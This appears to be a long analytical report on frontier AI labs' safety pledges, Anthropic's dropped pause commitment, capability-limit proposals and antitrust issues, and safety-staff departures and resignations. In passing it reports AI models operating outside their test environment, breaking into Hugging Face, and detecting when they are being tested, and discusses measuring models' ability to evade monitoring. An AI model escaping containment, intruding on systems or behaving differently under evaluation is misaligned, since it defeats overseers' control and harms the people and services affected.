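| April to July 2026 | Anthropic, versions 3.1 to 3.4 | Version 3.4 still separates the company's own plans from what it recommends to the industry | It "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
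| September 2026 | Anthropic promises outside evaluators access much like an employee's | The evaluators start work in October | Outsiders must be able to verify promises |

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 revision the most significant so far. The old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, and committed Anthropic to pausing if the safeguards were not ready. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low.

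The gap between the lists is clearest in the section on novel biological weapons. For models that could replace a scarce world-class specialist, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not steal the model or reliably get around its safeguards. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to send policymakers advice on early detection, but it does not promise to meet its recommended standard alone.

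Its reason closely follows the race model. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

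Anthropic changed the promise because it expected to face a choice between pausing and keeping up with competitors, a situation it admits "has not yet arisen". One can read this as honesty, since a company that knows it would break a promise should say so early. It also means that competition weakened the promise before it had ever required the company to pause.

Whether Anthropic broke a commitment depends on what it had committed to. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewriting of the policy, and who had pushed for the change for about a year, took significant responsibility for it. This person wrote that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause.

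A critic replied in the discussion of the same post that Anthropic employees had never described the policy in conversation as conditional on other companies, and had at most said they would revise it as they learned more. The 2025 text partly supports both sides. Its opening summary states the pledge without conditions, but a later passage allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Few readers would have learned this from the summary, and people who took a job because of the pledge have a fair complaint.

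Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far. Anthropic still promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and the new policy requires regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases, and public goals against which the company grades itself. These requirements have led to real scrutiny, including METR's harsh review of the August report. However, they only oblige Anthropic to disclose and explain, whereas the old pledge obliged it to stop.

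### Clauses that depend on rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had said it might adjust its own framework's requirements in response to a rival. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind also said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

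Each clause is reasonable by itself, because one company's restrictions on a dangerous capability protect very little if the capability is already available to everyone. But several such clauses together could have the effect that the race model describes. One careless release gives a second company a reason to relax its safeguards, which gives a third company a reason to do the same. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival limits how far it could relax its safeguards, but it could relax them further if the rival's became weaker.

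Late reports and short tests are harder to interpret. Companies can now automate much of their testing, so fewer days may not mean less testing. But the Financial Times quoted a person who had tested GPT-4 and said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. A tester with a few days would probably have missed them. The excuses for missing reports are also weakened because the company itself decides whether a model is "experimental" or "frontier", and it decides when it is in the greatest hurry to release.

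Other evidence is more favorable. Anthropic applied its costly ASL-3 safeguards on the day it released the model, though it had narrowed them eight days earlier. Both companies interrupted training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that September. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic the same month with a warning about extinction, said he had not so far seen the company compromise on safety. He had no reason to flatter it, so his statement is good evidence about its day-to-day conduct in the areas he could see. It is weaker evidence about the pledge to pause, which would have mattered only in a crisis that has not happened.

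The promises that lasted were mostly ones a company could keep while still competing. Blocking questions about weapons costs money and loses some customers, and admitting outside evaluators is inconvenient. The promise to stop, which could have made Anthropic lose its place among the leaders, did not last. A researcher relying on a lab's framework therefore has to look at what the company would lose in the worst case by keeping each promise, and whether the text allows the company to withdraw it.

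### Limits for every lab

If competition causes the problem, a shared limit could solve it, because no company would fall behind by being careful. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

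OpenAI then proposed a measure. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested using a model's perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge collection of writing. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

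Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores and admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). That knowledge could tempt a close rival to hurry under the 2013 model, but it makes a slower pace easier to sustain under Fudenberg and Koh's newer one. By publishing the scores, OpenAI is in effect betting that the newer model is right.

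On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs across the industry agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

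They also argued that careful labs need shared rules to avoid being left behind, and said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. In the race model, an agreement without checks or penalties changes nothing, because each team still gains by breaking it.

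Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that labs must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out these problems with his figures.

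Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but on a combined measure of ability that Anthropic uses, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to cheat. A company could, with almost no sacrifice, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

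He would therefore track three more things: a model's overall ability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measure the danger more directly, but they are harder to measure and easier to dispute than a single number. Pachocki had himself proposed using loss together with other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than the headlines suggested. It is encouraging that two rivals published their figures and argued in public about how to limit themselves, though neither has yet accepted a limit.

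### The antitrust obstacle

Even if the labs agreed on how much to slow down, American law might forbid the agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a pact to improve products more slowly looks very much like such an agreement. Amodei wrote that coordination would need government support and, for certain safety conversations, a narrow antitrust waiver.

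Within days, on 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's xAI is now called. They want an injunction and triple damages. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the claim concerns harm to people who pay for these companies' products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

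Amodei's remark about a waiver has become evidence against him because it suggests the companies knew of the legal risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, which the complaint presents as evidence of intent. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. If their theory succeeds, executives will have good reason to stop discussing a slowdown in public, where staff and outsiders can hold them to what they say.

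Pachocki's idea may be partly a way round the problem, since each lab would adopt the common limits individually and a company is free to slow down by itself. But the plaintiffs have already argued that a series of matching public statements amounts to an agreement, and matching limits would strengthen their case.

Lawyers disagree about how seriously antitrust law hinders cooperation between labs on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives the labs more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but would welcome guidance from the enforcement agencies. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. One of the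 specialists warned that industries have a long history of agreeing on anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Another pointed to a harder problem, the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and defended the ban as a protection for the public. Judges may therefore refuse to weigh a safety benefit against a loss of competition. Joint testing standards would probably survive a legal challenge because they leave companies free to compete, but an agreed ceiling on capability would be much more vulnerable.

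The labs asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, and the Trump administration criticized the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He also observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

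The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits some proposals better than others. An agreement to slow down equally would preserve the leader's advantage, whereas a fixed ceiling would let followers catch up. The ceiling would therefore disadvantage the leader most, unless the leader had helped choose one that suited it.

A law would avoid much of the difficulty, because companies that obey a legal limit have not made a private agreement. The complaint stresses that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has compelled the companies to slow down. Amodei's second essay therefore proposes legislation with required risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Until such a law exists, each lab can safely promise restraint only for itself, and Anthropic has already said it will not promise to pause alone.

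## What happened to safety work after departures and reorganisations

Safety promises also depend on the staff who carry them out, and frontier labs have lost many of those people since 2020. Most of the evidence about what happened next comes from OpenAI, which has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams and which reporters follow closely. Someone thinking of resigning can learn from these cases what a lab tends to lose and whether the research continues elsewhere.

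### The departures that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research when he left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, who worked in safety and policy, also left, and the colleagues who followed them had built much of GPT-3 and led the company's interpretability research. OpenAI therefore lost senior capabilities and safety researchers together.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an account of the quarrel by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker. While OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's investment, Amodei gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that got ahead. Altman agreed, but Amodei later found a clause that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He said Altman denied that the clause existed until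 Amodei read it aloud. Altman does not remember this.

OpenAI soon replaced part of what it had lost. In January 2021 it hired Jan Leike from DeepMind to lead alignment research, and a year later his team published InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a small model trained on human ratings to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This was probably the most influential alignment work OpenAI has done. But the company had begun that line of research before the split, and Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, had also left by early 2021. Interpretability recovered more slowly. Chris Olah, who had led it, took the work to Anthropic, and OpenAI's next large result in the field came in May 2023.

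The evidence on releases is mixed. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before launching it in March 2023. But Farrow and Marantz report that Microsoft released an early version of the technology in India without completing a required safety review, and that Altman did not mention this to the board during many hours of briefing. Nobody can know whether the Amodeis would have prevented that if they had stayed.

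### Superalignment and the promised 20 percent

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its task was to find ways for people to control AI systems smarter than themselves. William Saunders, a former member, writes that the team was preparing for the possibility that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence and then go further. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman had talked of endowing a prize before he came to favour an in-house team.

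OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, but nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said it could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth.

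All of Kahn's half-dozen sources said the team never got close to 20 percent. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told The New Yorker that it had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The team's roughly 25 people made up about 3 percent of OpenAI's staff at the time, and many of the other staff were not researchers. By these accounts, the team had less computing power per person than the company average, despite the special promise made to it.

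The two percentages are not directly comparable. The promise referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while The New Yorker's sources seem to have meant a share of whatever the company had while the team existed. If that total doubled, 2 percent of it would equal 4 percent of the July 2023 amount. The most generous reading of the promise allowed OpenAI to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year. On that reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it closed the team after ten months.

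The company's behaviour makes that reading hard to believe. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike called the arrangement "a pretty effective retention tool", so the unfulfilled promise may have kept people at OpenAI who would have done more elsewhere.

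Kahn's sources said that Sutskever played no part in running the team after the board's failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023. He left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Goldman (2024) reports that Leike urged the remaining staff in his farewell posts to bring about the cultural change the company needed. OpenAI told the team's remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over alignment research but moved to Anthropic in August.

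Five of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, and another said it had existed from the start. Sources also said that with Sutskever gone, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. Losing an influential ally in leadership may therefore have hurt the research well before anyone resigned.

OpenAI's priorities fairly clearly changed as a result. Altman and Greg Brockman said the company would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. The choice is defensible, because current models can do harm and researchers can test methods on them. But OpenAI had created its Superalignment team to prepare for models that nobody could yet test.

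The effect on publications is harder to see. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one. GPT-4, trained on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Kahn's source said the lack of chips had held back more ambitious ideas. In June 2024, a month after closing the team, OpenAI published a large interpretability study of GPT-4 with Sutskever and Leike among its authors. Someone who only counted papers by date would take that study as evidence that research continued without them.

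The closure probably had little direct effect on safety reports or launches, which were mainly other teams' work. The hurried testing of GPT-4o happened before Sutskever and Leike left, so their departure cannot have caused it.

Much of the research moved to Anthropic. Leike said his new team there would work on weak models supervising strong ones, better oversight of AI, and automating alignment research. This is close to what he had worked on at OpenAI. Fortune lists eight other researchers who had left OpenAI by August, several of whom, including Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, joined him. Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI lost much more than the field did, although Anthropic might have hired other good researchers if these had stayed at OpenAI.

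In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes suggested that the researchers might do better inside the main research group than in a separate team, but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. OpenAI made the same argument for a larger merger two years later.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the rest of the world were ready for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covered his exit as part of a longer run of departures. OpenAI moved the team's economists to its new chief economist and spread the other members across the company.

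In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, testified about its closure in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the Piedmont Exedra, she said the team had been particularly worried that a few companies might come to control most of the world's AI capability. Members could look for other posts at OpenAI, but she found none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and left. Musk's lawyers had chosen her as a witness because her evidence suited their case, but her account still shows how a company can lose a team's work by closing the team, even if it dismisses no one. Launching a product doesn't require research on the concentration of power, so other teams had little reason to take it on.

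Much of the work could continue outside OpenAI, since it does not need a lab's models or chips. Brundage later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. But OpenAI lost an internal critic who knew its plans, and an outside organisation cannot fully replace him.

The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in February 2026 is much weaker evidence, despite the team's name. Gizmodo describes the team as apparently the successor to Superalignment. But Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news, describes seven people whose job was to promote the company's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit humanity. TechCrunch, as quoted on Ftrain, also says the team explained the mission to the public and to staff. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) gives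 the team a more technical purpose related to the company's models. Platformer's account seems more reliable, because OpenAI created the team four months after closing Superalignment, under a different leader and with far fewer people.

When OpenAI closed Joshua Achiam's team, it transferred all seven members to other teams. Achiam became chief futurist and resigned that July. Counting this closure alongside Superalignment's makes OpenAI's record look worse than the evidence supports.

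### Mrinank Sharma's exit from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, which studied how to stop people misusing its models. He was first author of the original paper on Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic put into its products to filter dangerous requests. He resigned on 9 February 2026. In a public letter he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He described pressures at Anthropic to set aside what matters most, but did not name a decision he objected to.

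Anthropic kept using the classifiers after Sharma left, and soon moved more engineers to security work. Neither step suggests that the protection of its models collapsed without him. The effect of his departure on later projects is harder to judge, because nobody outside the company knows what he would have worked on next.

Later in February 2026, after Sharma had left, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Staff had been preparing that change for about a year, so his departure is unlikely to have prompted it. In August, Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. His departure did not create the gap, which must have opened by about September 2025, while he was still there, though it may have lasted longer because he left.

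Sharma planned to study poetry and did not take his research to another lab, so the field lost his skills, at least for a while, however well Anthropic filled his post. Leike continued much the same work after moving to Anthropic, which kept his skills in the field.

### OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left as part of the change. His work had included aligning models and testing them for dangerous capabilities. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Saachi Jain took over temporarily.

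Several other senior people left in the same period. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) mentions Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in July after less than a year and without a public announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

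Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the merger would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that safety staff who report to the head of research have less independence and less power to block a launch. Both effects are plausible. Researchers who see a model early can fix problems before they become harder to fix, but their manager also has to deliver the model on time.

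A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows how hard it is to tell whether a team has closed. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among existing teams. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and argued that no single team now had a full view of the risks.

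OpenAI then told TNW that it had not disbanded the team. It said separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain. TNW noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story, and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The two sides mostly agree about who does the work, but not about whether the arrangement still amounts to a team. The previous head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic only that February, moved to work on self-improving AI.

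The release record offers little evidence that the reorganisation stripped safety staff of their power. Under the old structure, OpenAI models had been operating outside their test environment for months before anyone caught them. In early August, just after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company called critical. In September it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain publicly defended the decision.

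In August, TNW suggested a useful way to judge OpenAI, which was to see whether it would announce its next pause itself or leave others to discover it. OpenAI announced the September pause itself, but it was under intense scrutiny after the incidents, and most of the people doing the tests were probably the same as before. A loss of independence might become visible only later, when fewer people are watching and a launch is more valuable.

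### David Robinson and the safety reports

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had overseen its safety reports and helped draft its safety framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's method of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable.

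Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. He considered whether he should have stayed to fight for different staffing and culture, but concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come largely from outside the company. He had hired a public relations firm, but said the decision to speak was his alone.

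OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Its spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), also listed improvements to training, monitoring, outside evaluation, and security in research and testing. The company had paused training and cancelled a release that summer, but it did so after its agents had caused incidents, which is the pattern Robinson objected to. The reply did not address his complaint about staff experience.

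It is too early to tell how Robinson's exit has affected OpenAI's safety reports. A fair comparison would also have to account for problems while he was there. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report in April 2025, when he was working on such reports.

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed the three employees mentioned earlier, all safety researchers accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). There is no reported link with his resignation. If the dismissals make the remaining staff more cautious about discussing their work with outsiders, they could reduce safety research in a way that headcounts would not show.

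### Meta's Responsible AI team

In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta, too, was splitting up its Responsible AI team, which it had created in 2019 to make its systems fairer and safer. Most members moved to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible development across the company.

The team Meta closed had worked mainly on problems such as bias, so its closure is weak evidence about what happens to research on catastrophic risk. Fifteen months later, Meta published its first safety framework, as it had promised governments. A company can therefore start new safety work without the team once responsible for safety, if someone outside demands it.

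### The available figures

No frontier lab regularly publishes how many safety staff it has lost, so the table combines the few figures available. The retention rates come from a 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, on technology hiring. The count of papers comes from *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) by Delaney, Guest and Williams.

| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
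|---|---|---|
| Staff still at the company after two years | Anthropic 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67%, Meta 64% | Covers all kinds of staff |
| OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, 2024 | From about 30 to about 16 | One former employee's count |
| Superalignment members whom OpenAI reassigned | About 25 | Does not show how many kept doing alignment research |
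| Mission Alignment members whom OpenAI reassigned | 7 | The team did little or no technical research |
| Safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, January 2022 to July 2024 | 80, or about 31 a year | Ends two months after Superalignment closed |

OpenAI's lower retention rate is consistent with accounts of its departures, but employees also leave for higher pay or to start companies. Daniel Kokotajlo's count is more relevant to a safety researcher. It amounts to a 47 percent loss, far above the normal turnover the retention figures imply. Olson's much higher count for 2026 probably covers different jobs, so it cannot show whether OpenAI has since rebuilt the group.

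### What other research groups lose

Economists have better data on what happens when leading scientists die. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied what happened to co-authors after 112 eminent life scientists died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. It fell most among those who worked on similar topics, even if they were far away, which suggests that losing the scientist's ideas mattered more than losing his or her help in the laboratory.

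If the same percentages held for a team of 25, the loss to the remaining members would equal the output of one or two researchers, on top of the leader's own work. The true figure for alignment research could be much lower, because a researcher who moves to another lab is still alive and publishing, so former colleagues can keep learning from their papers. It could also be much higher, because the leader of a lab team secures chips and staff for it, as Sutskever apparently did, which a co-author at another university usually does not do.

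Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares how science departments at German universities fared after the Nazi government dismissed many of their scientists and after Allied bombing later destroyed many of their buildings. Losing 10 percent of its staff reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much departments normally differ, and the effect lasted for decades. Losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

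This suggests that the loss of Superalignment's leaders may matter for longer than its shortage of chips. The comparison has limits, because a mathematician can work without an office but a modern alignment team cannot run its experiments without chips. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a lab can quickly make up for lost researchers by giving those who remain more computing power.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

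Both studies can isolate the effect of losing a scientist because death and persecution removed people for reasons unrelated to how well their research was going. Researchers who leave frontier labs usually do so for reasons closely tied to the progress of their work. Leike, for example, resigned after months of struggling to get enough chips. If his team's output had fallen the next year, the shortage might have caused both the fall and his resignation.

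Suppose a safety team publishes ten papers in the year before its leader leaves and six in the year after. Over the same period, a similar team that keeps its leader falls from ten papers to seven because the company has moved chips to products. The departure then explains about one of the first team's four lost papers, though an observer who looked only at that team would blame the departure for all four. If the leader publishes two papers a year at another lab, the net gain is about one paper, unless that lab would otherwise have hired someone equally productive.

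Safety work is hard to compare before and after a reorganisation because the teams change. OpenAI still employs people on every subject Preparedness covered, but they now work in a different structure. Some of the reassigned staff may also spend half their time on products, which their job titles would not show.

Companies also choose what to publish, and may hold back research that embarrasses them or helps competitors. A paper can appear long after its authors have left. Disclosure can also mislead. When OpenAI described the breakout of its models at a security conference, its safety record looked worse than that of a company that had kept a similar incident secret. Many of the best inside accounts come from anonymous sources, whose motives readers cannot weigh.

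Labs could collect better measurements without much difficulty. Each lab could report every quarter how many people spend most of their time on each kind of safety work, how many left, and how long their posts stayed empty. It could also report the share of chips each safety team received, calculated the same way each time. A list of projects started, stopped or handed to another team would show which research disappeared in a reorganisation, including unpublished work. The embedded METR team at Anthropic could check such figures without making the confidential parts public.

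Launch decisions need a separate record. A lab could log each time its safety staff asked for more testing or a delay, what executives decided, and whether the safety report came out on launch day. With several years of these records, outsiders could compare how often executives agreed to a delay before and after a senior safety researcher left, and check whether refusals were already increasing before the departure.

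## What people have achieved by leaving

Resigning ends a researcher's access to a lab, but it frees them to warn the public, examine labs from outside, campaign for laws or build something different. Buck Shlegeris has remarked that most people who leave do not criticise the company, which makes the famous protest resignations unusual. Someone who leaves quietly will have influence mainly through what they do next.

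### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI. He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

He had spent three years on pretraining, although some reports, such as ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), wrongly described him as a safety researcher. He had therefore helped build the capabilities he now feared, and he said he "definitely" regretted it in an interview with Time magazine, which also appeared as The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. He spent most of those three years at OpenAI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for only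 four months and left before any of his shares there had vested. He therefore had little experience of Anthropic and no special knowledge of its safety work. But because he had not worked on safety, nobody could dismiss his warning as a safety team's complaint about its budget.

Coxon made his case in seven posts. According to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted their fear in private. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's account of the episode, also quotes Coxon suggesting that the remedy might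 include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and objecting to a private company launching the final stage of AI development from its own Slack channels.

He told Time he had concluded that AI was speeding up and that it was "not under control". No single discovery made him leave. His main evidence of the speedup was OpenAI's recent announcement that about 10,000 of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. He feared what would happen once AI research sped up in the same way. As evidence that AI was not under control, he pointed to the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face. He also told Axios that models can now detect when someone is testing them, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

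Most of this was already public. Coxon revealed no secret incident or document, and mainly added testimony about what his colleagues believed. Critics saw this as a weakness. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what anyone should do. Axios wrote that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but that ignoring them would be reckless.

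Forlini's complaint is only partly fair, because Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban. He also told Time that, at a minimum, the leading companies should agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. The complaint about proof is harder to answer, because outsiders cannot check private conversations and a sincere fear may still be mistaken.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post had more than 90 million views within a day. By 13 September it had 169 million views and 164,000 reposts, by paddo's count. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026, which drew about 1 million in two days. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can account for several views, but the gap is far too large for repeat viewing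 to explain.

Seniority cannot explain it either. Leike had led a major research team. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI and later won a Nobel Prize. But hardly anyone outside the labs had heard of Coxon.

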